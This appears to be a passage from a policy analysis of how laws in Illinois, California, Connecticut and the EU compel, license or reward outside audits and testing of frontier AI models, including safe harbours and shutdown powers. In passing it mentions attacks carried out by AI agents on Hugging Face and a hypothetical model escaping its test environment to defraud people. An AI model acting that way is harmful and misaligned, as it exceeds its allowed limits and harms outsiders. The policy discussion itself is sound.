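It's unclear whether the auditor can test a model. The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published, but the Act does not mention access to the model itself. An auditor could argue that it can't confirm a promised safeguard exists without trying to get past it, and a developer could reply that its own test records are enough. If the developer won, the audit would not meet even AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, which normally includes some access to the model.

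The developer may also restrict note-taking and copying, impose confidentiality terms, and make the auditor read documents on company premises. These are sensible precautions for material about weapons or model weights, but they leave the auditor with fewer records if anyone later questions its work.

### Who can sign an Illinois audit

The Act requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result.

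An accounting firm that had hired a few machine-learning specialists could probably meet this standard. It wouldn't need a virologist, a chemist or a network-intrusion specialist, even though the plan it audits is mostly about weapons and cyberattacks. Such a firm may be qualified to check whether the developer followed its procedures, but not to judge whether the developer's biology tests could have found a dangerous ability.

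James and Chase Malackowski write in The Korea Times that Illinois has no licence, registry or certification for these auditors, and no board to discipline bad ones. They run AIQA Global, a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit if such a profession appeared, but their description is accurate. There are also no agreed standards for auditing frontier AI, although the Act mentions auditing standards.

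The Malackowskis also suggest that many specialist evaluators are ineligible because they have research relationships with the developers they would audit. This seems overstated, because the Act bans financial interests, not research relationships, and expressly allows a developer to pay its auditor. An evaluator that owned shares in a developer would clearly be ineligible to audit it. One that had accepted free computing time from the developer would be a harder case, because the Act doesn't define "financial interest".

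### What Illinois sees, and what it can do

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what it removed and why. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward.

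State officials can ask to see the report, but the copy they receive may still be redacted. The Act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, but it doesn't give them a routine way to do so. If the auditor finds that a safeguard against weapons questions is weak, that finding could be the first thing the developer redacts, for good reasons.

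A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own plan or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act.

A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold. Brundage and colleagues estimate that AAL-2 audits start at about the same price, so in the first year a developer might pay no more for skipping the audit than for buying a good one. The attorney general could perhaps treat the missing audit and the missing report as separate violations. Bad publicity would probably worry a large developer more than either penalty.

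The Act also sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so a developer that hires its auditor during 2028 could publish the results well into 2029.

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. It must also pay a share of the state's costs of running the law. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The filings give the state a list of the companies that will need auditors, but the state has no equivalent list of auditors.

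### California: approved auditors, but no duty to hire one

California has twice come close to requiring audits. In 2024, the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo third-party safety audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A California Assembly analysis quotes his objection that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

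Its successor, SB 53, originally required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed this clause in 2025 to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025). The version Newsom signed requires large developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. The plan has to cover the use of third-party assessors, but a developer doesn't have to let anyone else check it.

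In 2026, California turned to the auditors. SB 813, which became law on 9 September, creates a category of approved auditor, the independent verification organisation or IVO. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors apply, what they need to qualify, and when they can lose their status. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text. An applicant must show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must then consider at least whether the applicant:

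- can assess the risks of an AI system and choose suitable measures of them;
- has staff or contractors with enough technical expertise;
- manages its conflicts of interest;
- is free from the control of the companies it assesses.

A company may pay an IVO "reasonable market rates" to assess it, but the fee cannot depend on the findings. An IVO can lose its status for reasons that include misleading the agency, poor record-keeping and lapses in its own cybersecurity. The law therefore does much more than Illinois's to define a competent auditor, although the agency still has to decide what counts as "sufficient" expertise. For biological risks, the agency could require biologists or accept a general background in machine learning.

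SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO or have an audit. It also does not require an IVO to give the state its findings on a particular company. Each IVO must send an annual report to the agency and the legislature, but the report covers the IVO's own methods, governance and funding sources.

The law changed considerably in the legislature. An early version would have let the attorney general choose private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in court. A later version had a state commission write minimum standards and stricter "advanced" ones. Under that version, IVOs would have been what a 2026 California Assembly analysis called "super-auditors", able to judge whether a system exceeded the legal minimum. The policy nonprofit Fathom sponsored that bill.

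Legislators also narrowed the definition of an audit. An earlier draft covered audits of whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final law covers audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. An IVO must still know how to assess a model's risks, but the audit the statute defines is closer to the Illinois audit, which checks how a company runs itself.

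A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Unlike registration, approval as an IVO means that the state has judged an auditor's expertise in risk. AB 1405 doesn't require developers to buy an audit either.

The two laws may matter most outside California. Illinois developers will need auditors from 1 January 2028, and Illinois has given them very little guidance on choosing one. An independent verification organization (IVO) could point to its California approval as evidence of "demonstrated competence". SB 813 directs the agency to accept, where practicable, audits done for similar requirements elsewhere, so a single audit might serve in both states. But if California takes until its deadline just to write the criteria, no IVO will exist when Illinois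 developers start looking for auditors.

Newsom has tried to speed this up. His Executive Order N-9-26, issued on 18 September after the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, directed state agencies to bring forward work on SB 813 and AB 1405 and to recommend changes in the law by 16 November. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he wanted proposals for requiring external evaluators at AI companies and independent verification of the safety plans that SB 53 already requires. Such requirements would bring California closer to the bill he vetoed two years earlier. An executive order can make agencies work faster, but Newsom needs the legislature to impose a new testing duty on developers.

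### The November report and mandatory testing

The agency's answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. Under its proposals, the state would set baseline standards for AI companies, which would have to accept independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

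Testing during development would be a large change. A test limited to products about to be released would have missed the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. An Illinois auditor might ask whether OpenAI had followed its plan for such a model, while a California tester would be able to examine the model itself during development.

Under these proposals, IVOs would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or technical expertise. They would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites the Anadolu news agency. Regulators would therefore learn about the weak safeguard that an Illinois developer could black out.

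CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several more recommendations that affect testers. The state would consider assigning evaluators to developers instead of letting developers choose them. It would add a surcharge to the fees developers pay auditors and spend the money on CalCompute, a planned public computing service. The surcharge would make each audit more expensive, which would be a poor idea while audits are optional but matters less if developers have to buy them. The state would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which might help a paid tester who finds something a developer wants to keep secret.

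State officials could also order a developer to halt a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect even if the developer challenged it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift it when the danger passed. An IVO's findings would be an obvious source of evidence for such an order, so a developer that chose its own evaluator would have a stronger reason to choose a lenient one.

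None of this is binding without legislation. California's legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, when they returned to Sacramento. Newsom is about to leave office, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, told CalMatters that he would move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". In that statement, he didn't mention mandatory testing, the part that would create the most work for evaluators.

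### The EU: outside tests, if a developer can find a tester

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for the developer. But developers may do these tests themselves.

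The duty to use outside testers comes from the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models for serious risks, in addition to running their own tests. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation of people.

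Evaluators must be "adequately qualified", which includes having experience of testing models and expertise in the risk they are testing for, so a test for biological risk needs someone who knows biology. They also need good information security. Illinois doesn't require its auditors to have expertise in the risk, and California hasn't yet decided whether to require it of IVOs.

A signatory does not need outside evaluators if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed. It can also proceed without them if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. It must also justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

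Some exception of this kind is hard to avoid, because a developer can't hire a virologist who isn't available. But it makes the duty weakest in the fields with the fewest experts, which may include some of the most dangerous ones. A developer could also make its own search fail by offering a low fee, too little time or a contract that lets it block publication, and then report that nobody suitable had accepted. SecureBio took on the Astra test with very little time, and a stricter evaluator might have refused. The exception is tolerable only if the AI Office asks what the developer offered and whom it turned down.

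The chapter also requires signatories to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access after release to the most capable released version of a model, to its chain of thought if it has one, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants, and they promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test and publish responsibly. For a small nonprofit, free access to the version with the fewest safeguards could be more useful than a contract, because the nonprofit could choose its own questions. But the code doesn't guarantee it any money for staff.

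The results go mainly to the AI Office. A signatory sends it a report on each model, including any reports from external evaluators, and publishes a summary if one is needed to address the risks. European officials should therefore see more than officials in Illinois, though the European public may see less than the public there.

Developers don't have to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the AI Act, and it can argue that its own tests are enough.

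### The Commission's power to run its own tests

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, whether or not the developer has signed the code. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to do this if the information it has requested from a developer isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do the work.

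In these evaluations, the Commission picks the questions and the testers. Unlike OpenAI with METR, the developer has no contract with the testers that would let it block publication. But the power is for investigating particular concerns, not for routinely testing every model, and the Commission has to draw on the same small group of experts as everyone else.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks these rules or refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Illinois could demand at most $1 million for a first violation. The European penalty is much harder to ignore, so if the AI Office is willing to use its powers, the European rules will probably affect testing more than the Illinois ones, even for American companies.

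### Washington: a bill and a voluntary accord

The United States has no federal law requiring outside tests of frontier models. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a bill in the House of Representatives, so developers don't have to comply with it. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

A federal law could still change what Illinois requires. SB 315 lets developers follow federal rules instead of the state's, mainly on the condition that the federal rules on incident reporting and independent audits are at least as strict. A federal law that only required developers to publish a safety plan therefore couldn't replace the Illinois audit under this provision, but Congress could pass a law that expressly overrode the state's rules. Morrison Foerster notes that the equivalent provisions in California and New York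 don't mention audits.

In the meantime, the federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which no court can enforce. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

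A public promise can still create some work for evaluators, because breaking it is embarrassing and legally risky. But a company can keep the promise with a narrow audit, or withdraw it when testing becomes inconvenient, which is when an outside check would be most useful.

### How much work the rules create

The Illinois mandate looks unlikely to generate much spending on audits. If ten companies met both thresholds and each bought an audit at Brundage and colleagues' price for AAL-1, they would spend a total of $3–6 million a year, which wouldn't pay for many virologists. METR alone has raised commitments many times larger. The audits could still matter because they would recur every year and a developer couldn't lawfully cancel them after a bad result.

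The EU code could create more specialist work per company than the Illinois audit requirement, because it applies to each new model and covers several risks. A developer that released three new models in a year might need outside tests of each for biology, cyberattack, loss of control and manipulation. That would be 12 sets of tests, compared with one Illinois audit. The number would be lower if some models were exempt because they were no riskier than earlier ones, or if the developer searched for an evaluator and couldn't find one.

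| Type of rule | Rule | Position in December 2026 | Demand for outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compels outside checks | Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from January 2028 | One compliance audit a year for each large developer, with little need for domain experts |
| Compels outside checks | EU Code of Practice | Applies to developers that sign | Specialist tests of new models, unless a model is no riskier than an earlier one or the search for an evaluator fails |
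| Compels access for official tests | EU AI Act, Article 92 | Commission can fine developers since August 2026 | Occasional work for experts the Commission appoints |
| Licenses testers | California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by January 2028, with an order to move faster | None directly, but developers elsewhere may prefer approved auditors |
| Licenses testers | California AB 1405 | Law; the order covers it too | None directly; makes auditors easier to find and compare |
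| Only encourages testing | California SB 53 | Law since 2025 | Some, because developers must describe their use of third parties |
| Only encourages testing | White House accord | Voluntary | An auditor for each of six companies, if they keep their promise |
| Would compel testing | California's November 2026 proposals | Need legislation | Continuous testing of major developers' models, probably the largest demand of all |

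## Does protection from lawsuits lead to better testing?

California and Connecticut let developers refuse outside audits, so both states have tried to encourage audits by giving developers that undergo one an advantage in court if their model later hurts someone. The strongest form of this incentive is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a party from some legal consequences if it meets stated conditions.

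Developers agree to testing in order to get protection from lawsuits. The protection therefore improves testing only if certificates are hard to obtain and developers lose the protection when a certifier misses a flaw that a competent test would have found. Early proposals offered a lot of protection but met neither condition. The laws passed in 2026 offer so little protection that they probably won't change developers' behaviour much.

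### How the bargain works

The government first approves private certifiers, such as California's IVOs. A developer chooses one, usually pays it, and gives it access to a model or to records of how the company manages risk. The certifier checks these against a standard, tells the developer what to fix, and issues a certificate once it is satisfied. If the model later causes harm and the victim sues, the developer presents the certificate.

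Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to shut down a hospital's network, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The value of the certificate depends on which of three rules applies:

- **Full immunity.** The developer shows the judge its certificate and wins, even if it was careless. The hospital may never see the developer's test records.
- **A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care.** The court assumes that the developer was careful unless the hospital shows otherwise. This can be worth less than it sounds, because a plaintiff in an American negligence case already has to prove carelessness. It also doesn't answer a strict liability claim, where the developer's care is beside the point.
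- **Admissibility.** The jury hears about the certificate and decides how much it matters. The hospital can call its own expert to explain why the test was poor.

American courts often let a company show that it followed industry standards, so a law that only makes a certificate admissible may add little to what developers can already do.

### From immunity to a piece of evidence

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, set out an influential version of the bargain. Under his proposal, a developer could opt in to oversight by a government-licensed private body. If the developer met a heightened standard of care, it would receive "protections from tort liability for customer misuse of their models". Tort law covers most claims for injury and property damage. Dean Ball was a fellow at Fathom at the time, and Fathom later turned his idea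 into model legislation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

Ball would protect developers only from lawsuits over misuse by others. He thinks it would be odd to sue a phone company when a fraudster uses its lines. Under his proposal, a developer would still be liable if it lost control of its own model, for example if the model escaped from its test environment and started defrauding strangers. His safe harbour would therefore not have covered OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face. It also would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

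Several private certifiers would compete for developers' business. Ball would discourage lax ones by letting the government revoke a certifier's licence, which would end protection from lawsuits for all its clients. This would give developers a good reason to avoid a certifier with a poor reputation. But officials might hesitate to revoke a licence, because that would also punish careful developers that had chosen the same certifier.

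The first version of California's SB 813 went further by making certification an "affirmative defense to liability" for any personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called this "near total immunity". The protection also covered companies that used a certified model. If a taxi firm noticed serious safety problems in its certified self-driving software but sent its cars out anyway, and one killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued the firm or the developer.

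Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a "rebuttable presumption of due care on the part of the developer". Companies that only used the model lost their protection. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption without much difficulty, by offering admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. By June 2026 the presumption had been removed too. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version whose only protection was that failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a developer liable.

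The law that Governor Newsom signed in September keeps that promise and adds that, in a lawsuit claiming an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A law-firm commentary on Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

The sentence applies to an audit that someone has "performed", whether or not the developer passed. It covers audits done to a standard "identified under this chapter". Legislators had by then removed the plan for a state commission to write standards for AI systems, so it isn't obvious which audits qualify. A developer could perhaps also cite an audit in its defence against the attorney general, because the sentence isn't limited to private lawsuits.

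A plaintiff could use the same audit against the developer. Under the companion law, AB 1405, an audit report must describe the deficiencies the auditor found and how to fix them, and the auditor must keep the report for at least ten years. A developer that volunteers for an audit therefore risks creating the kind of record that makes firms reluctant to test.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's version is narrower and more carefully drafted. The state enacted it on 27 May 2026 as part of a broad AI law, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection will run a pilot from July 2027 to June 2030 and approve "not more than five" IVOs.

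Each IVO applicant proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how it will measure the result. The department must approve the proposal and sign an agreement on minimum standards with each IVO. An IVO also needs a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change, such as new training data or a new use.

Evidence of verification is "admissible solely in a civil action brought by a private party" over personal injury or property damage, and the harm must fall within the scope that the state approved. If an IVO had verified a model only against biological risks, the developer couldn't use the certificate in the hospital's lawsuit over a cyberattack. The developer also couldn't use any certificate in a case brought by the attorney general or a state agency, so the jury in a case like California's against OpenAI wouldn't hear about the verification.

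A developer loses even this benefit if it acted in a "wilful, wanton or reckless manner", materially misled the IVO, or failed to make a correction the IVO required. The last condition is probably the most useful, because it makes the protection depend on fixing flaws as well as looking for them.

But a developer doesn't automatically lose the benefit if its IVO missed something obvious. The state can withdraw the IVO's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the programme was meant to prevent and the accident reveals a "material deficiency" in the IVO's methods. Even then, the developer can show the jury its certificate.

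The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 18 months after it starts. Few lawsuits over a verified model are likely to reach a jury by then, so the department may have to do so without knowing how much protection a certificate gives in court.

### What a certificate does to the $5 million test

In an invented example, a good test costs $5 million and finds 80% of serious flaws, while a weak test costs $1 million and finds 10%.

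Now suppose the firm expects to pay for 10% of the harm to outsiders if it has no certificate and 2% if it has one. A strict certifier requires the good test, while a lenient one accepts the weak test.

| Firm's choice | Expected cost to the firm | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| No test | $15.0m | $105.0m |
| Good test, no certificate | $9.6m | $27.6m |
| Good test, strict certifier | $8.0m | $27.6m |
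| Weak test, easy certifier | $7.5m | $95.7m |

The firm buys the good test when no certificates are available. But if an easy certifier offers protection from lawsuits, the firm saves $2.1 million by switching to the weak test, which raises the expected cost to society by $68.1 million.

If only the strict certifier exists, the firm runs the same test as before, so nobody is safer. The firm saves $1.6 million because it expects to pay less to the victims of any flaw the test misses.

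The bargain works much better for a firm that fears what a test might reveal. If we again include the 30% chance that the good test records an unrepairable flaw, which would add $30 million in liability, testing without a certificate costs the firm $18.6 million, so it prefers not to test. If a strict certificate removed the extra liability, testing would cost $8 million again, and the firm would run the good test.

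Protection can also give firms a reason to buy deeper testing. Without it, a firm buys the harder test, which finds 90% of serious flaws, only if it expects to pay at least 47% of outside harm. If the harder test brought full immunity and the ordinary one brought none, a firm that otherwise expected to pay 23.5% would buy the harder test. But people hurt by the remaining flaws would receive nothing.

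Legislators could address the easy certifier by withdrawing protection when the good test would have found the flaw. Assuming the good test catches everything the weak one does, the weak test and its certificate would then cost the firm $13.1 million instead of $7.5 million, and the firm would go back to the good test. A court would have to decide what a competent test would have found, which is the same difficult question it faces in a negligence case.

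If the certificate counts only as evidence, the hospital can tell the jury that the certifier was lax, which achieves some of this without a special rule. But that depends on jurors being able to tell a good biology or cybersecurity test from a bad one, and they may just be impressed that the state approved the certifier.

### The case for the bargain

Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, sponsored SB 813 and welcomed Connecticut's pilot. It argues that "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits gives companies a "meaningful market incentive" to volunteer for verification. A state can therefore start using outside verification without first having to win support for a requirement. Connecticut's legislature passed the measure by 32 votes to 4 in the Senate and 131 to 17 in the House.

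Supporters also think that private certifiers can keep up with AI better than a government agency can. A group of academics and civil society experts told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that nobody can forecast exactly what AI will be able to do or when, which makes it hard for an agency to write rules. Independent experts could revise their standards as the technology changed and still answer to the government. This is a good argument for using private experts, but it doesn't show that developers should get protection from lawsuits in return, because it equally supports a law that makes developers hire those experts.

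Fathom had an interest in the first California bill. It told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify as certifiers. It says it takes no corporate donations, including from frontier developers, so its interest was probably more in influence than in profit.

### The case against it

The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent people suing companies, argued that courts can already consider whether a company met a good safety standard. The group said a developer can tell the jury that it complied with a certifier's good standard, but injured people shouldn't lose their rights because of a poor one. The group has an obvious interest in lawsuits, but its argument is hard to answer, and the final version of SB 813 came close to its position.

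Even partial protection can cost victims a lot, because most lawsuits settle for an amount that depends on the victim's chance of winning. Suppose a hospital lost $10 million and has a 40% chance of winning. Ignoring legal costs, a reasonable settlement is about $4 million. If a certificate halves the hospital's chance of winning, it can expect about $2 million, and it may also need to hire experts to challenge the certifier's methods. A victim with a smaller loss might not find a lawyer willing to take the case.

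The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis also warned of a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers lower their standards to win clients. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has raised a similar concern, pointing out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Ball expected this objection and included safeguards, but his system still depends on the government noticing lax certifiers.

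According to the committee's analysis, if a company that uses a certified model loses its protection only for intentional misconduct, it is better off not looking for dangers, because then nobody can show that it knew about them. Immunity can therefore increase the legal risk of knowing about dangers instead of removing it.

Industry groups also opposed the bill, even when it offered near-total immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce complained about vague terms such as "heightened care", and TechNet, a technology trade association, feared that certifiers would ignore industry's expertise. These groups represent many companies besides frontier developers, so their opposition doesn't prove that OpenAI or Anthropic would have declined the offer. But it suggests that a promise of protection doesn't easily persuade companies when they can't tell how to earn it.

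### What environmental audits show

The United States has decades of experience with a similar bargain in environmental law. Companies that looked for their own violations worried that regulators would use the results against them. In 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded with its Audit Policy, which it revised in 2000.

The policy has nine conditions, including that a company must find the violation voluntarily and before a regulator or an outside plaintiff would have identified it, report it within 21 days, and normally correct it within 60. If the company meets all nine, the EPA waives the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation. If the only condition it misses is finding the violation through a systematic audit or compliance system, the EPA waives 75% of that part. The EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rules.

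For example, suppose a factory saved $50,000 by delaying a repair and would normally pay another $200,000 based on the seriousness of the violation. It would owe $50,000 if a systematic audit found the problem, and $100,000 if an employee found it by chance.

More than 20 states, starting with Oregon in 1993, went further and passed laws that kept companies' environmental audit reports out of court, gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they reported, or did both. The EPA opposed laws that kept audits secret, partly because the secrecy made serious violations harder to investigate.

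In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel used data on facilities that reported their own violations under the Audit Policy to study what made facilities more likely to report. Facilities were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. They were also more likely to do so if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they reported.

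In *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007), Sarah Stafford found a similar pattern in hazardous waste. Frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose violations than facilities with little chance of an inspection. Those that disclosed were then inspected less often, so some may have reported small violations to keep inspectors from finding larger ones.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, compared violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more likely to involve missing reports than emissions. This suggests that a regulator who judged the policy by the number of disclosures would have overestimated how much it was learning.

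The evidence on whether companies behaved better is more encouraging but harder to interpret. Stafford's earlier study, *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (2005), linked policies that encouraged self-policing with better compliance with hazardous waste rules. Madhu Khanna and Diah Widyawati, in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance* (2011), studied facilities owned by large American companies and linked self-auditing to better compliance with the Clean Air Act. But companies that choose to audit themselves may be more careful in other ways, and regulators mostly learn about violations at the facilities they inspect.

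Short and Toffel returned to the question in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), using data on facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had poor compliance records. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement.

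The EPA and the states never stopped inspecting, so none of these studies cover leniency without any threat of inspection. But they give little reason to think that leniency alone would have worked well.

### How far this carries over to AI

American AI regulators have much less leverage over developers than the EPA had over factories. The EPA could send an inspector to a factory and compare its emissions with a legal limit. No American agency routinely inspects frontier developers, and there is no legal limit on how much help a model may give with a virus or a cyberattack. A developer that doesn't report a flaw therefore runs a smaller risk than a factory did, and a regulator would find it harder to tell whether a reported flaw was serious or trivial.

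Another difference is that the EPA gives leniency to a company that finds, reports and fixes a specific violation, and its policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm. A certified AI developer gets its advantage by passing a check, and uses it only after someone has been hurt. Connecticut's rule on required corrections comes closest to the EPA's approach, but it doesn't require the developer to tell the state about the flaw.

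A closer copy of the Audit Policy would reduce fines for a developer that found a dangerous flaw, told regulators within weeks, and fixed the flaw or restricted the model before anyone was hurt. This would lower the legal risk of knowing about a flaw without reducing victims' compensation. Flaws that nobody knows how to fix would need different rules, because developers could not safely report them under a 60-day repair deadline.

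Leniency encourages disclosure only if the normal penalty is large and the regulator might find the flaw anyway. Illinois's fines are so small that even waiving them completely would be a weak incentive. The European Commission can offer a much stronger one because it has its own tests and much larger fines.

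## Do testing mandates create enough good evaluators?

A law that requires firms to buy outside tests can give evaluators a steadier income than voluntary agreements do. An evaluator that expects the same customers every year can hire a virologist permanently, train a less experienced colleague, and pay for a secure place to run dangerous tests. Under voluntary agreements, an evaluator may be invited a few days before a release and then have no work for months.

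Oakland Privacy, a group that supported California's registry of AI auditors, told legislators that "the creation of new markets causes human beings to pivot to fill the void". The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that AI auditing lacked standards, rules of professional conduct and sufficient resources. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records both positions.

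Earlier mandates for hiring software, online platforms, medical devices and defence contractors give each side some support. Auditors appeared quickly where the law let almost anyone do the audits, but much of their work was shallow. When laws required assessors with proven expertise, too few were available, and governments had to delay the requirement or phase it in.

### What a mandate needs in order to work

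For a mandate to produce good evaluators, at least four things have to be true:

- The regulator catches enough of the firms that skip the test to make skipping it a bad bet.
- The law says what a test must cover and how to tell a good one from a bad one.
- Evaluators have time to recruit and train people before the first deadline.
- Firms can't satisfy the law with a cheap test that finds little.

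The last condition matters even if the regulator is strict, because a firm that would rather not find a flaw can buy the cheapest test the law accepts. An evaluator that employs a virologist has to charge more than one that sends out a questionnaire, so it loses the contracts, and the new spending goes to people skilled at questionnaires.

The second condition is also hard to meet. In The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski argue that professions that check other people's work form around an agreed way of measuring something. Underwriters Laboratories, for example, began in 1894, when an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical products. Illinois is asking for such a profession in frontier AI, where measurements aren't yet that settled, as METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

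### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor check the tool for racial and sex bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results. The city passed the law in late 2021 and delayed it twice, so employers and auditors had more than a year and a half to prepare.

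The audit's central calculation is simple. If a tool advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, the "impact ratio" for women is their selection rate divided by men's, 40% over 50%, or 0.8. Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

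For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants that the employer used such a tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the sample came from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about employers such as restaurants and warehouses. The students may also have missed some reports.

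A longer search by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), reported in *Auditing the Audits*, didn't find many more. After hundreds of hours, they had found 44 reports by November 2024, covering 116 audits of individual tools. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Eleven auditors had produced the reports, an average of four each in 16 months, and three firms accounted for more than half. Some auditors also did work their clients never published, but this is still very little business on which to train new staff.

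The demand wasn't reliably annual either. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of them.

### How employers decided that the law didn't apply

Local Law 144 covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that ranks candidates by their scores therefore needs an audit, while another using identical software doesn't if it says that its recruiters give more weight to the interview. Outsiders can't check how much weight the recruiters actually give to each.

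Consumer Reports contacted the employers for Wright and colleagues. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and some were probably right. But a missing audit could mean that the employer has no such tool, has one that falls outside the definition, is still looking for an auditor, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the public can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

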